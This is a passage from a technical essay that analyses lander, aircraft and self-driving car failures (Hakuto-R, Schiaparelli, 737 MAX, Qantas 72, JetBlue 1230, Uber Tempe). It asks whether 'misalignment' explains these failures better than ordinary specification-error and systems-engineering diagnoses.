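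Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace chose the final landing site only a month before the December 2022 launch, after extensive testing for a landing on the plain. The company concluded that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route. Draper, a US engineering company, developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because of the requirements it had set.

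### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on October 19, 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired ESA's inquiry, reports its findings in *ExoMars 2016*. The lander's software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up rotation rates from a motion sensor. When the parachute opened, the lander swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second and briefly rotated faster than the sensor could measure.

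The sensor set a flag when it reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the estimate had the lander almost upside down.

Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. It lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). At the same rate of error, a 15-millisecond flag would have made the attitude estimate wrong by only about 2.5 degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

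The radar altimeter gave correct distances, but the software had to combine them with the estimated attitude to get a height. If the radar measured 3.7 kilometers to the ground, for example, the result would be roughly

3.7 × cos 165° ≈ −3.6 kilometers

which is below the surface. A consistency check between the radar and the motion sensor failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without it. It had no check on whether the attitude was plausible or the altitude positive.

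Because the estimated altitude was negative, the software released the parachute early and ran the thrusters for only 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometers and hit the ground at about 150 meters per second.

The two landers followed opposite rules when the altimeter and the estimate disagreed. Hakuto-R's software stopped using the altimeter, while Schiaparelli's started using it after five seconds. Both rules failed because the designers had prepared for a faulty altimeter but not for a faulty estimate. Always preferring the altimeter over the estimate would therefore have helped Hakuto-R but not Schiaparelli.

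### The three diagnoses

| Diagnosis | Hakuto-R | Schiaparelli |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | None found in the rangefinder, and the gate did what it was for | None found in the motion sensor, radar or software |
| Specification error | The rejection rule made no allowance for a 3-kilometer cliff | The requirements did not control how long the flag lasted or handle a saturated sensor safely |
| Violated assumption | A large gap between reading and estimate means a broken sensor | The lander will not rotate faster than the sensor can measure |

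ispace's statement says that the software most likely "did not perform as expected", which sounds like a malfunction. But the same statement describes a function that did exactly what ispace had included it to do. What the company had not expected was the effect of that function over a crater rim.

The inquiry found that Schiaparelli's software had performed as specified, including a sign error that came from an incomplete requirement but did not affect the outcome. The motion sensor worked normally in tests after the crash. Its flag lasted too long for the mission, but the main contractor had not specified the duration properly, and nobody had measured it when accepting the sensor. It is hard to call this a malfunction without a requirement that the sensor failed to meet.

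The conditions that violated both assumptions were foreseeable, unlike a newly raised crane in a drone's path. The crater rim was a permanent feature of the landscape. The inquiry concluded that engineers should have expected Schiaparelli's high rotation rates, because NASA's flights and wind-tunnel tests had shown similar parachute behavior. One of the project's own simulations had already exceeded 150 degrees per second. "Specification error" is therefore the better main diagnosis for both crashes. For Hakuto-R, the error dates from the change of landing site, when a requirement that had suited the plain no longer suited the mission.

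### Can an estimator be misaligned?

On the narrow view, both crashes were mistakes, since neither estimator tried to do anything or represented harm. Hakuto-R is a harder case than the three drone crashes because its rangefinder supplied the correct altitude and its software discarded it. Someone could argue that the lander crashed for an intrinsic reason under Shah and colleagues' broader meaning of "know", which covers anything a system could in principle predict.

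Defenders can reply that the lander had the correct altitude in memory without knowing it was correct. It had two conflicting altitudes and a rule for choosing between them, and nothing in it marked the rangefinder's value as the true one. This reply is convincing if "know" has its ordinary meaning, but less so under the broader definition, because the rule was part of the system and its designers would not have endorsed its effect over the crater.

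More specifically, the gate was misaligned with the filter under Chin and colleagues' definition, while the filter's own target remained aligned with the mission. The filter's target was an accurate altitude, which suited the landing, and the lander crashed because the filter missed that target. The gate's target was to exclude readings far from the estimate. Excluding them would have protected the filter's accuracy over a plain, but ruined it over the rim.

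The same analysis explains little about the Schiaparelli failure. The lander's software made a calculation error by adding up a capped rotation rate as if it were the real one, and describing that error as a conflict between goals explains nothing further.

Leveson's approach starts from the whole mission. In her terms, each lander's process model no longer matched reality, and the feedback that might have corrected it was available on board. An investigator would also ask why nobody revised the rejection rule when ispace changed the landing site. ESA's inquiry looked at the organization in a similar way. It found that the project had given up backup electronics because it was short of money, and that pressure to meet the launch date had encouraged shortcuts in how the lander handled faults.

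### Would "misaligned" have led to a different repair?

The fixes proposed after both crashes came from ordinary engineering analysis, which did not require deciding whether the estimator had a goal. ispace said it would change the software and simulate a wider range of conditions. ESA's inquiry recommended checks that altitude is never negative and never falls from 3.7 kilometers to below zero in one second. It also recommended backup modes, such as using the radar to work out which way was down.

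Carpenter and D'Souza describe another remedy for filters that have begun rejecting readings because P is too small. Operators can reset P to a larger value without changing the estimate. In the invented lander example, raising the standard deviation from 100 meters to 1,000 widens the gate just enough to admit the 3,000-meter jump. The gain is then 0.9999, so one correction removes all but 30 centimeters of the error, apart from sensor noise.

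If the altimeter had really failed, the same reset would have added an error of almost 3,000 meters. The handbook also recommends a command that lets operators accept, block or force each type of measurement, but they would still have to work out which source was wrong. Operators on Earth could not do this during a Mars landing, because radio signals take minutes to arrive.

The opposite danger is accepting false readings, and false lidar readings apparently caused two Amazon drones in Oregon to shut down in mid-air. A gate like Hakuto-R's might have rejected those readings and kept the motors running. Whether such a gate helps or harms depends on whether a broken sensor or a sudden change in ground height is more likely on a particular route.

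Better evidence can help tell the two apart. If a lander is descending at 10 meters per second and its rangefinder readings also fall by 10 meters each second, the rangefinder is probably not stuck, even if every reading is 3 kilometers higher than the estimate, though it could still have a constant error. A terrain map would resolve more cases, because the filter could predict the jump at the rim and accept it.

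When ispace changed the landing site, it could have found the problem by asking when the gate's target might conflict with the landing. It could also have found it by asking which of the software's assumptions the new site would break, which leads more directly to the missing terrain. Treating the estimator as an untrusted component, as Shah and colleagues suggest for misaligned AI, would have meant adding a monitor to catch false data. Hakuto-R already had such a monitor in the gate, which was there to check the rangefinder.

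## Stabilization and flight control: three aircraft cases

Flight control software can move an aircraft in response to a false reading within a fraction of a second. Software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a Qantas Airbus A330 and apparently a JetBlue Airbus A320 pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The Boeing and Qantas cases began with a false reading of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Pushing the nose down is therefore the right response to a high reading, but it is dangerous if the reading is false.

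### The Boeing 737 MAX

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, describes the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to the 737 MAX for two reasons. First, the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests suggested that they would worsen the feel of the control column at high angles of attack. Certification rules do not allow the column to become lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. Second, the MAX had to handle enough like its predecessor for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

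MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, its angle so the aircraft flies steadily without constant pressure on the column. MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. It moved the stabilizer back when the angle of attack fell.

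The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only the one connected to the flight control computer in charge of that flight. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with their trim switches. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again, because Boeing had assumed that pilots would have completely trimmed the aircraft by then.

Boeing had also given MCAS more authority during development. It first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that low-speed maneuvers needed more. The stabilizer can turn only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two uncorrected activations could move it the full distance, compared with seven under the old limit.

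Partial corrections were not enough either. Suppose the trim indicator starts at 5 units, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. Each time MCAS activates, it moves the trim down 2.5 units and the pilot moves it back up 1.5. After three rounds the trim is at 2, and the fourth activation drives it to zero. Under the old limit, the same pilot inputs would have fully reversed every activation.

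On other 737s, pulling back on the column cuts off nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. A proper installation test would have exposed the error, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done one, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

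On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times before the captain switched off the electric trim, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the problem began. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned him that the aircraft was diving. The crew continued to Jakarta, trimming by hand, while a false stall warning shook the left control column for about 96 minutes. The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, but he did not report the stall warning or that he had switched off the electric trim.

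The aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610. Once the flaps were up, MCAS commanded nose-down trim at least 26 times, and the pilots trimmed nose-up at least 34 times. For most of the flight, the captain's corrections kept the trim above 5 units. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The trim fell almost to zero, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. About a minute after the handover, and 11 minutes after takeoff, the aircraft hit the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019).

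Less than five months later, on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crash killed all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Ethiopia's accident investigator, EAIB, published its *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* in 2022. A library summary of the report describes four uncommanded nose-down movements and again traces them to a false reading from a single sensor.

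### What Boeing had assumed about pilots

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing rated the effect of an unwanted MCAS activation "major", the second-lowest of four grades, so the rules did not require a detailed failure analysis or a second sensor. In the simulator, Boeing tested an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees, but not the full 2.5 degrees or a false angle-of-attack reading. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected crews to trim each one out.

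The assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. On Flight 610, the captain responded to the first activation in under two seconds by pulling on the column, but he used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds. The crew was dealing with several warnings at once, and the flight manual did not mention MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out because it worked automatically and pilots were unlikely to encounter it in normal operation.

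The display software was supposed to alert pilots whenever the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, a warning that might have helped. Because of an error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing found the error in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

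Investigators disagreed about how far to blame MCAS. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions, the sensor repair, the incomplete maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. The Ethiopian report named only MCAS in its probable cause and called its activation "unrecoverable", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, took the highly unusual step of publishing separate comments. The trade magazine Aviation Week also objected, in an article headlined *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

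The crew of the Lion Air flight to Jakarta recovered from repeated activations, but that does not establish that the Ethiopian crew could have done so in their circumstances. The US investigators treated pilot response as partly a matter for the manufacturer. In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account how all the cockpit alerts might affect what pilots notice and do.

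Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Under the changes Boeing described to KNKT in 2019, MCAS would compare both sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, which would have prevented the Lion Air activations. It would act only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and it could never move the stabilizer further than pilots could counteract by pulling on the column. Boeing also planned to make the missing alert work on every MAX and to revise the manuals and training.

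### Qantas Flight 72

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on a 2008 accident, describes how a false angle-of-attack reading pitched an A330 down, even though its flight control computers had two other sources for the angle. On October 7, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the computers commanded the nose down.

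These computers have full authority over the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down. They processed the three angle-of-attack values as follows:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, each computer compared the three values. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, the computer ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. To calculate its commands, the computer used the average of the first two values. If either strayed too far from the middle value, the computer held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
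3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computer accepted the current average once, without comparing the values again or limiting the size of the jump. It then returned to normal operation.

A lasting fault did no harm, because the computer rejected the faulty unit before the hold ended. A single short spike was over by then. But if a first spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly when the hold ended, the second one went straight into the calculation. ATSB gives the values that Airbus used to reconstruct the first pitch-down. One sensor's value had jumped to 50.6 degrees while another read 2.3, so the computers used

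(50.6 + 2.3)/2 ≈ 26 degrees

Two protective functions could respond to such a high angle. One could move the elevators by up to 4 degrees and the other by up to 6, and the computers added the two commands. An input above 30 degrees would have disabled the first function, but averaging had brought the false value below that limit.

Using the middle value would have blocked the spike, since the other two units were working normally. Airbus avoided it because two of the three sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both can be wrong when the aircraft slips sideways. Suppose the true angle is 3 degrees, the left sensor reads 3 and both right sensors read 6. The middle value is 6, whereas the average of one left and one right sensor is 4.5. The designers' rule was more accurate in a sideslip but gave less protection against one rare pattern of spikes.

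The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet (about 200 meters). The command lasted less than two seconds, but the pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

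Many of the spikes arose when the air data unit attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. Investigators could not determine why. They considered software faults, interference and a high-energy particle striking a chip, but could neither confirm nor rule out a particle strike. The same unit had produced spikes on the same aircraft in 2006 without upsetting the flight.

Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the flight control system in the early 1990s without finding the gap in the rule. Its engineers had considered two sensors failing together, but not repeated spikes from one. After the accident, Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with a unit with this fault, then redesigned the rule. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, improved the unit's built-in fault detection but could do little to prevent the spikes without knowing their exact cause.

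Hakuto-R's software had rejected a good altimeter's readings for the rest of the flight. The A330's computers made the opposite error by accepting a bad value after 1.2 seconds without checking it.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

On October 30, 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in smooth air and clear weather. The aircraft lost about 100 feet (30 meters), and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reprints these preliminary NTSB findings from January 2026.

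The suspected part is one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports from the airline's filing that JetBlue identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it.

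On November 28, Airbus announced that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short ferry flights without passengers. The action covered about 6,000 aircraft and replaced L104 with version L103+.

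It is unclear whether solar radiation caused the pitch-down. Airbus's notice describes a weakness in the computer, which does not show that a particle struck it on October 30. The NTSB's preliminary findings, published while the investigation was still under way, refer to "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and do not mention the Sun.

The two explanations are compatible. A particle can change a value in a chip's memory, and good software should detect the change or limit its effect. High-energy particles also reach cruising altitude from outside the solar system, so proof that a particle had corrupted the computer would not show that it came from a solar flare.

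### Comparing the repairs

| | 737 MAX | Qantas 72 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the part meet its specification? | MCAS did, but the sensor and the disagreement alert did not | The filtering rule apparently did, but the air data unit sent false values | Apparently not, though the cause is unsettled |
| Did the trigger match what the aircraft needed? | No, the high angle of attack was false | No, the high angle of attack was false | No, the aircraft was in steady cruise |
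| What did the repair change? | MCAS's inputs, repetition and authority, plus the alert, manuals and training | The filtering rule and the air data unit's fault detection | The computer's software version |

JetBlue 1230 is the closest of the three to a plain malfunction. The A320's sudden nose-down movement served no purpose in smooth cruise, and nothing so far suggests that any requirement called for it. If investigators find that the requirements for L104 left out a necessary protection against corrupted data, the diagnosis will have to include a specification error. Even then, saying that the elevator computer had a goal at odds with the flight would add nothing to the explanation.

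Qantas 72 combined a malfunction in the air data unit with a specification error in the filtering rule. The protective functions had a suitable target, keeping the aircraft from stalling, and Airbus could repair the rule without changing that target. "Misaligned" describes this accident poorly because, as with Schiaparelli, the software had the right target but used a wrong number.

The 737 MAX is harder to dismiss in the same way. MCAS would also have behaved properly with a correct sensor, but only one of the three planned changes to MCAS, the comparison of the two sensors, concerned its input. The other two correct how MCAS interacts with the crew, and they would matter even if the comparison failed. If both sensors read 21 degrees too high, they would agree and the comparison would not stop MCAS, but MCAS would act once instead of 26 times, and the pilots could overcome it by pulling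 on the column.

This makes the 737 MAX the best of the three examples of misalignment in the wide sense. MCAS and the pilots moved the same stabilizer in opposite directions, much as the two altitude loops over the plateau worked against each other through the same motors. In both cases, the designers had failed to settle which controller should prevail. On earlier 737s, pilots could prevail by pulling on the column, but Boeing had removed that option for MCAS.

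Finding the repairs did not require the word "misaligned", however. KNKT used ordinary engineering terms to criticize the single sensor, the repeated activations and the increased authority. "Specification error" covers all three, provided that engineers apply it to MCAS and the crew together and not only to the document that describes MCAS.

### Three readings of the 737 MAX

A defender of the narrow view would call both crashes mistakes. MCAS had no representation of passengers or of a crash, and none of its inputs measured how hard the pilots were pulling. It activated repeatedly because of a reset rule and a sensor reading that stayed high, though this may have looked like stubbornness from the cockpit. Nothing in MCAS hindered Boeing's engineers when they changed it.

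The case is more debatable under the broader meaning of "know" in Shah and colleagues' definition. MCAS did not receive the correct reading from the other sensor, so in that respect it is an easier case for the narrow view than Hakuto-R, whose software received the correct altitude and discarded it. But MCAS did receive the airspeed, and an airliner at 300 knots could hardly fly level with its wing at more than 20 degrees to the air. Its inputs therefore arguably contained evidence that something was wrong, although nobody had written software to use it.

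On the wide view, MCAS's target helped the aircraft during a real approach to a stall but endangered it when the sensor reading was false. A defender of this view could also look for conflicts among Boeing's own goals. Making the MAX feel like its predecessor served the aim of avoiding simulator training. That aim conflicted with safety if it discouraged Boeing from teaching pilots about a function they might have to switch off. This part of the argument is conjecture, because KNKT does not establish that this was Boeing's motive for omitting MCAS from the manual, and Boeing gave a different reason.

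The systems view accounts for more of the evidence. The same aircraft flew with the same software and the same faulty sensor on two consecutive flights, landing safely after the first and crashing on the second. The rest of the system differed. On the first flight, an extra pilot was in the cockpit and the captain used the cutout switches, but the maintenance log did not pass on what he had learned. In Leveson's terms, Boeing's safety analysts also had a wrong process model, because they expected pilots to trim out every activation. The FAA's specialists may not have known about the higher limit, since Boeing had not updated the main safety assessment for the stabilizer.

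On this view, investigators do not have to choose between blaming MCAS and blaming the crew, the main dispute over the Ethiopian report. Boeing relied on pilots as one of the controls to contain a false activation, so the design should have accounted for their likely behavior from the start. Leveson's method would turn that into a requirement on MCAS itself, that it must never move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract with the column. Boeing adopted almost exactly this limit after the crashes.

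## How errors pass from one component to the next

The faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 pushed the nose down only because MCAS moved the stabilizer in response to its reading and the crew failed to reverse the movement. Engineers can trace some failures like this to one part that produced a wrong value. In other cases, every part works acceptably when tested alone, and the harm comes from the connections between them. Control engineers can distinguish these cases exactly in simple loops, but this is harder in driving software, where an error may change form, for example from a wrong object label to a late brake command.

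### A good loop with a bad sensor

Suppose a gust would move an uncontrolled drone by d, and the drone's altimeter is wrong by n. If y now stands for the true height and not the estimate, the altimeter reads y + n, and the altitude loop responds to the difference r − (y + n). Let L be the loop gain, the number of meters by which the controller and drone together respond to each meter of difference. Then

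y = L(r − y − n) + d

Solving for y gives

y = Tr + Sd − Tn, with T = L/(1 + L) and S = 1/(1 + L)

S and T always add up to 1. If L is 99, S is 0.01, so a gust that would have lifted the drone 10 meters lifts it 10 centimeters. But T is 0.99, so an altimeter that reads 20 meters too high makes the drone fly 19.8 meters too low. If the loop also adds up past error, L has no limit for a constant bias, so T is exactly 1 and the drone flies the full 20 meters too low.

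The loop receives the setpoint and the sensor error only in combination, so both have the same multiplier, T. No tuning can make the loop follow the setpoint and ignore the sensor error. To tell the two apart, engineers need information from outside the loop, such as a second altimeter of a different kind.

L also depends on how quickly a signal changes. Motors cannot move a drone up and down 50 times a second, so T is close to zero for sensor noise that fast, and the noise hardly moves the drone. S is then close to 1, so the loop cannot counter gusts that fast either. S and T are complex numbers, so at intermediate speeds delays can make both larger than 1 in size while they still add up to 1.

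The engineer Hendrik Bode found that if a loop's components are stable without feedback and its response fades quickly enough at high frequencies, the integral of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero. Reducing |S| in one frequency band therefore increases it in another. If feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size in one band, and the increase is spread evenly over a band four times as wide, disturbances in the wider band grow by a factor of 10<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.8. A drone retuned to resist slow changes in wind may therefore fly worse in choppy air.

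### Two stable parts can form an unstable whole

Suppose two drones carry a long parcel between them. To keep it level, each drone copies 0.9 of the other's deviation from the planned height. Either drone is stable next to a partner that holds its height. Now a steady updraft lifts the first drone by 1 meter. The second rises by 0.9 meters, which raises the first by another 0.81, and so on. In total, the first drone rises by

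1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 meters

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, generalizes this. A part's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal, measured over the signal's whole duration. If two stable parts with gains g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub> feed each other and g<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub> is less than 1, the combination is stable. A disturbance then grows by at most a factor of 1/(1 − g<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub>) at the point where it enters.

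If the second drone copies 1.2 times the first drone's deviation instead of 0.9 times, the product is 1.08 and the theorem gives no guarantee. In this case the drones do climb without limit, because each round adds more height than the last.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the first drone moved in the opposite direction to the second, and both responded gradually, the first drone would end up only about 0.48 meters (1/2.08) too high with the same gains of 1.2 and 0.9. The single altitude loop with a gain of 99 also fails the condition, but it can still be stable because its feedback opposes the error.

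The fault is in the pair of gains, so it would be arbitrary to blame either runaway drone. The same was true when an engineer sped up a drone's position loop until its attitude loop could not keep up. Reducing the first drone's gain from 0.9 to 0.8 brings the product down to 0.96, and reducing the second's from 1.2 to 1 brings it down to 0.9. Either change restores stability, although the updraft could still have 25 times its direct effect after the first change and 10 times after the second. Engineers can call this a specification error only in the specification of the combined system.

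### Errors that change form

Gains describe how errors pass between components well when an error keeps the same form, such as meters of height, but errors often change form. If a drone flies at 15 meters per second and its position message arrives 0.2 seconds late, the reported position is 3 meters behind the drone, even if the GPS receiver measured it perfectly. A value can also arrive under the wrong label, as some did on Qantas Flight 72.

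Counting related readings as independent turns a small error into overconfidence. Suppose a filter averages ten barometer readings, each with a standard deviation of 2 meters. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 2/√10, or about 0.63 meters. But a change in the weather affects all ten in the same way. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.9, the true figure is

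2√((1 + 9 × 0.9)/10) ≈ 1.9 meters

The filter then combines this average with a reading from a laser altimeter whose error has a standard deviation of 1 meter. The laser should get a weight of about 0.78 under the Kalman formula, but the filter gives it only 0.29. The drone therefore makes little use of the laser, its better sensor, even though each sensor meets its specification.

Other errors do not spread, because the next component does not use the information they affect. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors, states this as a set of rules. An upstream error can cause a planning error only if it changes something the planner uses, such as an obstacle's position, class or predicted path. The planning error can cause a physical impact only if it changes the commanded motion and no later control or safety override neutralizes it. Some of these steps can happen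 only in certain scenes, such as a lane change.

### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the chain of errors from the car's data. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software reported no sensor failures, but it never labeled her a pedestrian.

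The software predicted an object's path from the object's label and earlier positions. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary. The software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
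| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Software can detect from two positions a second apart, but not from one, that an object is moving sideways toward the car's lane, whatever the object's label. The wrong labels therefore did most of their damage by causing the software to discard correct measurements.

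The software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, and its braking could increase by at most 5 meters per second squared each second. Within these limits, a car traveling at 44 mph (about 20 meters per second) needs about 41 meters to stop, a distance it covers in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. By this estimate, the radar detected the woman 3.5 seconds before the last chance to stop. At that last chance, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

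The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits. It then began "action suppression", a one-second delay in braking meant to allow time for the software to check the hazard or the human operator to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

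The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had looked down toward her phone for five of the last six seconds, and investigators judged that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and its weak measures against operator inattention, among other factors.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Uber and Volvo had reasons not to run both systems together. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting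 commands, so connecting the systems could have caused new failures.

The classifier's wrong labels contributed to the death, but they would have done much less harm if the software had kept the woman's earlier positions. Uber made that change after the crash, and also allowed the software to use its maximum permitted braking to reduce the severity of a collision. Both of the original rules can be called specification errors, because the software followed them as designed. Uber's reliance on the operator was a violated assumption, though the violation was foreseeable. The delay comes closest to misalignment in the wide sense, because it was meant to avoid unnecessary maneuvers, and that aim worked against protecting the woman. But describing the failure as misalignment leaves out the lost positions, and the emergency might never have arisen if the software had kept them.

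### How often do errors get through?

Most short-lived errors in driving software cause no harm. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this by corrupting values in two driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. They defined a car's safety margin as the distance it could travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needed to stop. A fault was critical if it reduced a positive margin to zero or less.

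About 5,000 random fault-injection trials over several weeks revealed no safety hazard. Among trials that flipped a single bit, 1.93 percent silently corrupted data and sent the car wrong commands, but the software recovered every time. Another 7.35 percent of injections crashed or hung the computer, failures the researchers expected backup systems to handle.

They then used a statistical model of how values influence each other to choose faults and moments that were more likely to be dangerous. Simulating all 98,400 candidates would have taken 615 days, but they used the model to select 561 in less than four hours. When injected, 460 of these faults caused hazards, all associated with 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, a car traveling at 33.5 meters per second (75 mph) had a margin of 20 meters until another car changed lanes and reduced it to 2 meters. Raising the throttle command from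 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused a crash.

The comparison with random testing is less dramatic than it looks. If the 5,000 random trials had sampled that list evenly, about 23 of them should have caused hazards. The random trials probably included many milder faults, such as single flipped bits. The study is still good evidence that the danger of a fault depends heavily on the scene where it occurs.

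Jha and colleagues attribute the recoveries partly to the software recalculating its state 60 to 100 times a second, and partly to its filters and smoothing controllers. These defenses work much better against brief errors than lasting ones. If a filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new reading, one altitude reading that is 20 meters too high shifts the estimate by 2 meters, and the error then fades. Thirty such readings in a row shift it by about 19 meters. The error in Tempe was a lasting one, with wrong labels continuing for more than four seconds.

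More recent research looks at how errors in perception, the software that detects and identifies objects, affect driving. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) represents perception as the true scene plus an error, like the altimeter's reading of y + n. Engineers can then study how missed detections and noise affect the control loop without modeling the neural network that produced them. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same method for sudden random jumps, noise and bounded bias. To use this method, engineers need to know what errors to expect, which is difficult when a rare scene, such as a person walking a bicycle across a dark road, produces unusual ones.

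Standard test scores for perception also count all errors equally, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. But a car traveling at 15 meters per second can stop for a parked van by braking at 1.9 meters per second squared if it detects the van 60 meters away, and has to brake at 7.5 if it detects the van only 15 meters away. The paper proposes estimating this kind of effort for every perception error. It found no earlier metric that did so directly, so measurement of how perception errors affect control is at an early stage.

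Bad plans can come from errors in perception or in the planner itself. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a trained planner that generates 60 possible paths and selects one. In one of its failures, the perception software missed a vehicle that came into view partway through the maneuver, and the car hit it. In another, the planner ranked an unsafe path above workable ones. The paper identifies the ranking as the more promising part to improve, because the planner sometimes picks a bad path even when most of the 60 are good.

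### Robotaxi recalls

Companies that recall robotaxis in the United States must file a description of the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Some of these filings describe errors that passed between components.

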